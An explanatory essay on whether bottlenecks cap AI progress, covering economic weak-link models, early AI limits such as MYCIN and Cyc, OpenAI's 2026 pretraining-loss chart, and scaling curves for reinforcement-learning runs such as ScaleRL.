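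These limits apply only while the set of automated tasks stays the same. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but had kept improving their machines, the country would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. On this account, most growth came from removing what they call weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. The estimate is fragile because they relied on a ChatGPT research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated and when, a measurement they themselves call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicated, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

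Long-run growth depends heavily on whether the last few tasks are automated. According to Aghion and colleagues, when σ is below 1, growth can explode only if machines take over every task. Jones and Tonetti simulated one economy that can never automate 3% of its tasks and another that eventually automates them all. When they based the simulation on past US growth, the two economies followed almost the same path for 75 years. After that, growth exploded in the fully automated economy and eventually fell to a low rate in the other. If every sector's machines improved as quickly as the computer industry's, full automation would produce the explosion around 2060.

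Critics expect the weak links to disappear sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects earlier automation and therefore growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about how long each weak link will last.

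### A lasting cap or a temporary one

A bottleneck may limit a system for a long time, or it may attract enough effort to remove it. Some kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases.

| Evidence | Favours a lasting cap | Favours a bottleneck that will fall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the slow part | Small gains despite years of well-funded work | Clear gains soon after serious work begins |
| Effort needed for each further gain | Rises steeply | Stays level or falls |
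| Alternative approaches | All fail for the same reason | At least one does better, even if only in small trials |
| The whole system | Slows as the slow part takes up more of the time or cost | Keeps improving while a different part becomes the slowest |

Rising spending on the bottleneck is weak evidence for either prediction, because we would expect it under both. Armourers and lathe makers both put more work into the part that was holding them back, but they differed in how much improvement they got from that work.

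A cap may also apply only to the current approach. More effort would not have extended Edison's 110-volt supply across a state, but investors could have inferred little from that about the future of electricity.

### Bottlenecks in AI before 2020

The cases below describe systems that have long since been replaced. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution refined human vision and movement over millions of years, which makes them feel effortless, but did not do the same for chess or mathematics.

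The paradox also reflects how people wrote AI programs at the time. Checkers has a few exact rules, so a programmer could write them down and let the computer search through possible moves. Nobody could write down rules for picking out a cup in any photograph.

Expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from human specialists, had the same weakness. One of the best known, MYCIN, used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for bacterial infections. In a trial published in 1979, specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, a higher share than for any of five Stanford faculty members. But MYCIN had no information beyond its rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that, for a patient with cholera, it would recommend only two weeks of antibiotics, which would probably kill the bacteria, but not before the patient died.

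Researchers worked on this bottleneck directly. In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Over the following decades its staff entered millions of statements, but the system never came close to a person's general common sense. This is good evidence of a lasting limit to what handwritten rules can achieve.

Moravec's paradox stopped holding for some tasks, such as recognizing objects and transcribing speech, after researchers switched to deep learning. In deep learning, neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers, learn from examples instead of following written rules. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. A neural network failed on about 15% of the photographs, while the best rival method failed on 26%. By 2015 the winning network's error rate was below 4%, compared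 with about 5% for a person in an informal test. In 2016, Microsoft researchers reported that their system transcribed recorded telephone calls about as accurately as professionals.

Images and speech suited deep learning because researchers could collect huge numbers of labelled examples that resembled the cases the system would meet later. Reasoning often requires combining familiar pieces in an unfamiliar way, and networks were much worse at that. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks got more than 99% of new commands right when the training examples covered similar combinations. When "jump" appeared in training only on its own, they got about 1% right on longer commands that contained it, such as "jump twice", even though they had learned "walk twice" and "run twice".

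The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that year that deep learning might be approaching its limits and that researchers should combine it with methods that manipulate explicit symbols. Deep learning models had indeed performed poorly, but deep learning had been the leading approach for only about six years, far less time than Cyc had spent on common sense. Researchers later made large gains in reasoning while still using neural networks, by training much bigger ones on text and then adding reinforcement learning. The new models did well on several test sets that earlier models had done poorly on.

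## Pretraining: an apparent stall and a second rise

From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, language models improved mainly because developers pretrained bigger ones on more text. In 2024 and 2025 many observers concluded that this approach had reached its limit. Figures that OpenAI released in November 2026 suggest that progress in its pretraining stalled for nearly three years, but they also show steep improvement afterwards.

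### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts how much a model's error falls when developers use more compute. A common form is

error = E + a·C^(−α)

The error is log-perplexity, C is training compute, and E is the floor, the lowest possible error. The constants a and α come from the fit. The term a·C^(−α) is the reducible error, the part that more compute can remove.

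At α = 0.05, ten times more compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so it removes only 11%. Halving the reducible error requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. The millionfold figure in Ord's essay comes from this calculation.

| Compute | Reducible error left at α = 0.05 | At α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 71% |
| 100 | 79% | 50% |
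| 10,000 | 63% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 13% |

The first column of results is close to those in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They fitted a formula without a floor. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their exponents for model size and amount of text combine to an α of about 0.15. Part of the difference comes from the floor, because an error that levels off above zero seems to fall more slowly when it is fitted with a formula that falls toward zero. The millionfold figure is therefore at the pessimistic end, since halving the reducible error takes roughly a hundredfold increase with the later fit.

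Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. With a hundred times more compute, a developer should train a model ten times larger on ten times more text.

The scaling law has diminishing returns throughout. An extra unit of compute cuts the error by α·a·C^(−α−1), which shrinks as C grows. The law is not an S-curve because it has no early period of growing gains and no inflection point, even on a logarithmic compute axis. It predicts disappointing returns on large training runs, so such a return is not by itself evidence that the law has broken down.

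If compute grows fourfold a year and α is 0.05, the reducible error falls by about 7% a year. A flat stretch on a chart of error over time can mean that developers have stopped adding compute, that the error is close to its floor, or that the scaling law no longer applies because developers have run out of good text. These explanations lead to very different forecasts, and much of the argument about pretraining was over which was true.

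### The case that pretraining had hit a wall

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, left the company in 2024. That November he told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference a month later, he predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing while the supply of text was not. He said there is only one internet and compared its text to fossil fuel. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research.

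Text is limited, but developers were still some way from the limit in 2024. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that year that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The full stock was about twenty times as large, which by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule would be enough for a 400-fold increase in compute. Developers could run short of particular kinds of text much sooner, though, and would probably run out of the best text first.

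Other evidence came from what the companies did and did not release. In December 2024, Understanding AI's article *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that the leading developers had released smaller models with surprisingly strong results that year, but no dramatically better large ones. Anthropic had promised a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus for 2024, then removed the date from its website. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

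OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. The response was lukewarm. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier step from one numbered GPT model to the next had increased pretraining compute roughly a hundredfold.

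There was also a case that pretraining still worked and that companies had good reasons not to release their largest models. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved about as much as expected for its scale. In this account, Anthropic kept Opus for internal use, to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and help judge Sonnet's output. Understanding AI explains that this could make commercial sense because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so if it could transfer most of the ability to the cheaper model, it had little reason to sell the expensive one.

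Chips were also scarce. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 AI processors at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations, which GPT-5 would have needed to stay on trend, would have occupied around half of them for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. Meanwhile, researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models, mainly through reinforcement learning. Transformer therefore called the slowdown "a pause, not a halt", and reported that researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

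Both sides were working from leaks, prices and estimates. Pretraining losses would have been the most direct evidence, but the leading companies kept them secret.

### What OpenAI published

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of pretraining losses in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted AI developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on log-perplexity, until they could monitor their models better. The chart covers OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The company measured each one on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data.

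GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The newest models are below 0.8, and Pachocki mentions one at about 0.76. These differences are larger than they look. The geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next token is about 37% at a score of 0.99, about 40% at 0.91, and about 47% at 0.76.

The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that losses on the chart differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was the exception, at 0.876. Losses began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2.

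In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR fitted the series with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards it fell by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

The sevenfold figure can mislead because the slower line averages two different periods. Most of the fall in log-perplexity before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, when it dropped by 0.08 in a year or less. After that it was almost flat. The 2026 rate is far more than seven times the rate in the flat years, but at most about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fit also uses only about a dozen models, so neither the date of the break nor the slope after it is very certain.

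### What caused the second rise

Pachocki attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't divide the credit between research and compute.

Working from public information, the forum commenter gw (2026) reaches a similar view in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as combining two years of delayed research. OpenAI could then also use the computing capacity it had built up in the meantime for several larger runs over the next five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but treats it as the default explanation, which any more dramatic one would have to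 improve on, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

This explanation fits the timing of the break and Transformer's reporting a year earlier on scarce chips. It would also make part of the 2026 rate temporary, since a company can use up a backlog only once. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, log-perplexity fell by 0.23 in about four years, or between 0.05 and 0.06 a year. If the stall and the rise were parts of one delayed improvement, that average is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

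The chart cannot settle the matter because its horizontal axis shows dates. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka says he would like to see the same plot against training compute. The newest models would lie on the old scaling curve if OpenAI had simply resumed spending, and below it if the company had found a better recipe.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has found better training recipes. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is less than a tenth of the compute GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend.

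Sutskever had said that more of the same would not be enough and that the field needed new ideas. He was partly right if research caused much of the second rise, but his prediction looks worse if the main cause was larger training runs.

### Which abilities came at which level

Pachocki argues that log-perplexity matters because new abilities have appeared as it fell. He says that GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4, at about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train its later reasoning models. He reports major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results when it moved to a model at about 0.76.

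He expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also admits that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would come at which level, so the pattern is hard to test. As thezvi notes, many things at OpenAI were improving at once, so the jump in mathematics may not have come from the lower loss. Testing a model at 0.76 without the newest reinforcement learning, or an older model with it, would help separate the effects of loss and reinforcement learning.

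### Doubts about the measurements

According to thezvi, Toby Ord suspects the shape of the chart is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

With a small test set, the gap between two models at 0.904 and 0.902 could easily be chance. But OpenAI scored every model on the same data, and a fall of about 0.14 over several successive models is much harder to explain as chance.

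The choice of data is a bigger problem for the 2026 rise. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given what OpenAI trained them on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. The same reasoning applies to new models, because if OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on other text. Raschka says developers adjust the amount of code in the training mix, among other things. A second series on general text would show how much of the improvement is specific to code.

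A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, mainly affects the plateau. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens gives an equally good model a higher, and therefore worse, score. Suppose a model's errors on a file add up to 900 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.90. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens and the total stays at 900, the average rises to about 0.95. That increase is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the flat line after GPT-4 may hide some progress. The switch would not explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

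Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, close to the value for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Another company can therefore reach similar values, but one model isn't enough to confirm the shape of the trend. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies instead report bits per byte, which measures error per unit of text and so doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

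*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. Anthropic's loss also fell over time, and 机器之心 reports a large drop for an unreleased model from November 2026. This makes it less likely that the recent fall at OpenAI is only an artefact, although the two companies' absolute values may not be comparable.

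Finally, nobody knows the floor, so the same fall in loss could represent very different gains in effective compute. If α is 0.05, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would be equivalent to about a 37-fold increase in effective compute with a floor of zero, and about a 9,000-fold increase with a floor of 0.5. Wherever the floor is, the 2026 rate can't last, because at 0.156 a year the loss would go from 0.76 to zero in about five years. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as it nears the floor, but he also expects each small gain there to bring a larger increase in ability. If he is right, a future plateau in log-perplexity will be poor evidence that models have stopped becoming more capable.

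### Why capability rose during the stall

Log-perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes models far more capable without lowering their log-perplexity. Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows his figures for four OpenAI models, taken from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese news report.

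| Model | Release | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely changed, but the index rose by 22 points in under a year. When Epoch AI launched its index, it equated about 5 points with one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the rise corresponds to more than four doublings. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but a lower index than either reasoning model. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

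Overall progress sped up during the stall. Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* dates the speed-up to the months when developers introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist adds that the index's speed-up in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, the company whose pretraining was flat.

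In 2025, test results gave good reason to think that AI was accelerating, even though pretraining at OpenAI was levelling off. Someone who followed only the largest training runs had good reason to think that AI as a whole was levelling off too, but would have made a bad forecast of what the models could do.

Reinforcement learning did not replace pretraining the way jets replaced propellers, because it starts from a pretrained model and builds on what that model has learned. A developer can improve either one separately, and a better pretrained model may make further reinforcement learning more productive. The stall in pretraining also looks more like the result of a loss of investment than of a physical limit, because chips were scarce and other research offered cheaper gains. Progress seems to have resumed when investment returned.

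No one could have learned this in 2025 from a flat line on a chart of loss against time. It would have helped more to know whether the few large runs that companies attempted had reached the loss that the scaling curve predicted. SemiAnalysis claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had, but Anthropic had published no figures that outsiders could check.

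## Reinforcement learning: the curve inside one training run

Outsiders can check reinforcement learning (RL) in a way they could not check pretraining in 2025. Several groups have published whole training curves, fitted a formula to the early part and compared its predictions with the later results. Within a single run, gains usually shrink eventually, and an S-curve often fits the results well. But the curve's ceiling applies only to that model, set of tasks and training method.

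### One training step

Most of the published studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or a close variant of it. The starting point is a pretrained model, which has usually also learned to imitate worked solutions. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The model makes several attempts, often 16, at the same problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it gives the possible tokens.
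2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training procedure subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The procedure adjusts the model so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

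If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The procedure makes every step in a successful attempt slightly more probable, including detours that didn't matter, without identifying which steps led to the success. This works because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. Over thousands of attempts, the increases in their probability add up, while the changes to other steps mostly cancel out.

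### Why gains speed up and then shrink

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The table shows how often a group of 16 contains both successes and failures.

| Success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 attempts include a success and a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
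| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |

A model that rarely succeeds therefore learns slowly at first. Each success makes further successes more likely, which gives the procedure more to reinforce, so progress speeds up. It slows again when few failures remain.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model chooses between one method that always works and one that never does, and p is the probability that it picks the working one. Under a basic form of RL that skips the division by the standard deviation, p rises at a rate proportional to p² · (1 − p)², so it rises about 640 times faster at 50% than at 1%. Over the training run, p follows an S-curve, although not exactly a logistic one.

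A real training set contains problems at every stage, so the average score rises more smoothly than the score on any one of them. The average flattens, possibly well below 100%, when the model solves some problems nearly every time and the others almost never, because neither group offers much to learn from.

### ScaleRL

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and several universities, is the most detailed study of these curves. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor running for one hour). Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 53,000 maths problems. At each step, the model attempted 48 problems 16 times each, and an attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long. In a typical run, 64 processors generated attempts and 16 updated the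 model.

The team kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of these, and the share of correct answers was its pass rate. To the pass rates they fitted

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time and B in place of k.

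The next table works through an invented run with R0 = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | just under 0.60 | 0.03 |

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the run's pass rate rises slowly, then faster, then flattens. On a linear axis, every GPU-hour adds less than the one before it. The first 1,000 hours add 0.20 to the pass rate, and the next 9,000 add 0.16. If B is above 1, as it was in the study's large runs, the gains per hour grow at first even on a linear axis, but they start to shrink before compute reaches Cmid. In the standard 8-billion-parameter run, they started to shrink at about 1,400 GPU-hours.

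Khatri and colleagues usually excluded about the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because early results in the less stable runs were erratic. During that period the pass rate rose quickly and almost in a straight line. Their study is therefore good evidence that RL runs flatten, but weak evidence that they start slowly. The model had learned from worked solutions before RL began, so it may have been past the slow stage on most of the problems.

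### How well early results predicted later ones

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running 80 GPUs for 52 days. A curve fitted to results from the first 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the later results lay close to that curve. The team repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters for each token. A fit to the first 16,000 hours predicted results up to 45,000 hours about as well. Three identical shorter runs gave ceilings that varied by at most 0.015 either way, so the team treats differences within 0.02 as noise.

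These tests were easier than the number of hours suggests. By the fitted formula, the longest run had made 93% of its climb at 50,000 hours and 98% at 100,000, so the second half of the run can have added only about 0.03 to the pass rate. Scout had made about 90% of its climb when the prediction began. The results show that a developer can use early data to predict roughly where a run will level off once it has made most of its gains, but they don't show that anyone can forecast the ceiling from the first tenth of a run.

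The predicted ceiling still depended on the choice of formula. Scaling laws for pretraining are usually power laws, which here would take the form A − D/C^B, with D a constant. A power law fitted to the same run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times. The two formulas are almost the same late in a run, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when the team fitted it to late data.

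Some runs stopped improving for a different reason. When the team copied DeepSeek's recipe, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The model's attempts had grown so long that many hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Once 10% to 15% of attempts were cut off this way, performance typically fell and did not recover unless someone intervened. A curve that flattens or drops like this results from a fault in the training, which the developer may be able to fix.

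### Which choices raised the ceiling

The study mainly aimed to find out which design choices change the ceiling, A, and which only make a run reach the same ceiling sooner. It tested choices one at a time on a basic recipe, and two raised the ceiling substantially. These were the loss function, which determines how strongly a training step may change each token's probability, and numerical precision. Precision mattered because the processors that generated attempts and those that updated the model rounded their calculations differently, so they calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

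Other choices mainly affected efficiency. These included how the procedure averages the loss over attempts, how it scales the advantages, and whether it penalises long answers. Sending each new version of the model to the generating processors immediately, even halfway through an attempt, also improved efficiency because the processors spent less time idle.

The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which skips problems where all attempts get the same reward and drops any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time. They then varied its scale. The fitted values for some of these runs were:

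| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL (768 attempts per step) | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 512 attempts per step | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 attempts per step | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and more attempts per step both raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. After about 11,000 hours, the standard run had made 95% of its eventual improvement, while the run with longer attempts had made only half. A developer who compared the two early on would have picked the one with the lower ceiling.

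A ceiling is harder to credit to any single choice within the recipe. When the team undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly all of the ceilings stayed within 0.02 of the original. Going back to the older loss function, for example, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left A about the same. A choice that fixes a serious weakness in one recipe may also be redundant in another. Precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped Scout.

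### Straight lines and power laws

Several later studies describe RL gains with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Such a line has no ceiling, but in the middle of a run it is hard to distinguish from an S-curve. In the invented run above, the pass rate is 0.29 at 300 GPU-hours, 0.40 at 1,000 and 0.50 at 3,000. A straight line through the first and last of these points comes within 0.001 of the middle one. At 30,000 GPU-hours, however, the line gives a pass rate of 0.71 and the S-curve gives 0.59.

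*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formulas directly on a real model, with mixed results. The team trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, for 200 steps, and both formulas fitted very well. They then continued to 350 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on 48,000 maths problems stayed closer to the straight line. A second run, with 5,000 coding problems added, bent away from the line, and the S-curve predicted its average score better. Predictions were reliable for maths tests in both runs, but less so for coding and planning tests.

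The same researchers derived both formulas from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability towards strategies that work. In that model, each formula is a close approximation over a limited stretch of training. This explains why both fit well, but gives no reason to trust either far beyond the data.

Leading developers have also reported straight lines. In April 2026, Meta published a chart for its Muse Spark model in which success on the training data grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Microsoft AI (2026) describes the RL system behind its MAI-Thinking-1 model as "optimized for sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps, and shows results on a maths contest and a set of hard coding problems. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so these curves must eventually flatten. Meta's chart is also weaker evidence than a test on new problems, because a model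 can improve on the problems it was trained on without improving as much on others.

A power law did well across a wide range of model sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, and fitted

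log L = −k · log C + E

where k and E depend on the model's size. Each doubling of compute then cuts the failure rate by the same percentage. Fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula closely predicted the results of the 72-billion-parameter one, and the same form also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models.

This formula assumes the failure rate eventually falls to zero. ScaleRL's longest run is a reason to doubt that. A power law fitted to its earlier data also implied an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the run levelled off near 65%. Tan and colleagues say their models were still improving rapidly over the range they studied, so their runs may have been too short to show a ceiling.

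Their results do show saturation as models get larger. Bigger models gained more from each increase in compute, but k levelled off, following k = Kmax / (1 + N0/N), where N is the number of parameters and N0 and Kmax are constants. Increasing model size beyond 32 billion parameters brought little extra benefit. At first the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one with the same compute, because it could complete more training steps.

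All of these language-model studies use self-contained problems with answers that a program can check. Khatri and colleagues left agents, which act over many steps, for future research. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a project called EdgeBench fitted a similar S-curve to agents' scores, but it plotted them against how long an agent works on a task, not how much training it has had.

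### What the ceiling is a ceiling of

The ceiling A partly results from how performance is scored, since a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Earlier RL research on games often used measures without an upper limit. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The agents' Elo rating, a measure of playing strength also used in chess, rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that the slope was the same for every board size.

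Single-player games lack an opponent to measure strength against, and their scores often rise unevenly. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) therefore rates each agent by the least compute needed to train an equally good agent. On this measure, performance followed a power law in model size and in the amount of play. However, the measure cannot be used to predict how well an agent will do with a given amount of compute, because it is itself defined by compute.

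*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) applies Elo ratings to single-player games. Every agent played the same levels of Starpilot or Craftax, and in each pair the agent with the higher score counted as the winner. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, enough for the stronger agent to win about four times out of five. The team fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings from runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and tested it on runs with up to a hundred times more compute. Unlike average game scores, the Elo ratings extrapolated well.

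At 10^19 operations, the agents' ratings were about 80 points below the prediction in both games. This could be the start of a bend, or the settings may not have been the best for that scale, since the team tried only one configuration per game. Either way, RL kept producing large gains across four orders of magnitude when the measure had room to show them. These small game-playing networks are very different from language models, so this isn't evidence that a language model's skill at maths would grow in the same way.

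The ceiling also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. ScaleRL's pass rates come from new problems of the same kind as the training problems. In some runs with fewer attempts per step, scores on separate tests stopped improving while the pass rate was still rising. The models that Tan and colleagues trained on maths got better at other maths tests but only slightly better at coding and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles.

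A better starting model raises the ceiling too. Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of pretraining more systematically, using chess because they could control all of the training data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with RL, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

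Lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths. Shen and colleagues mostly fitted straight lines, because few of their runs were long enough to reveal a ceiling. For the one model size where they could estimate ceilings, the ceilings also rose as pretraining loss fell. If the pattern holds for much larger models, the drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 should also have made its RL more productive.

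Finally, the ceiling depends on the training recipe. Rounding error caused much of the trouble in the run that leveled off at 0.52, so that result did not show that RL had reached its limit on those problems. A plateau in one run does not limit what the next recipe can do.

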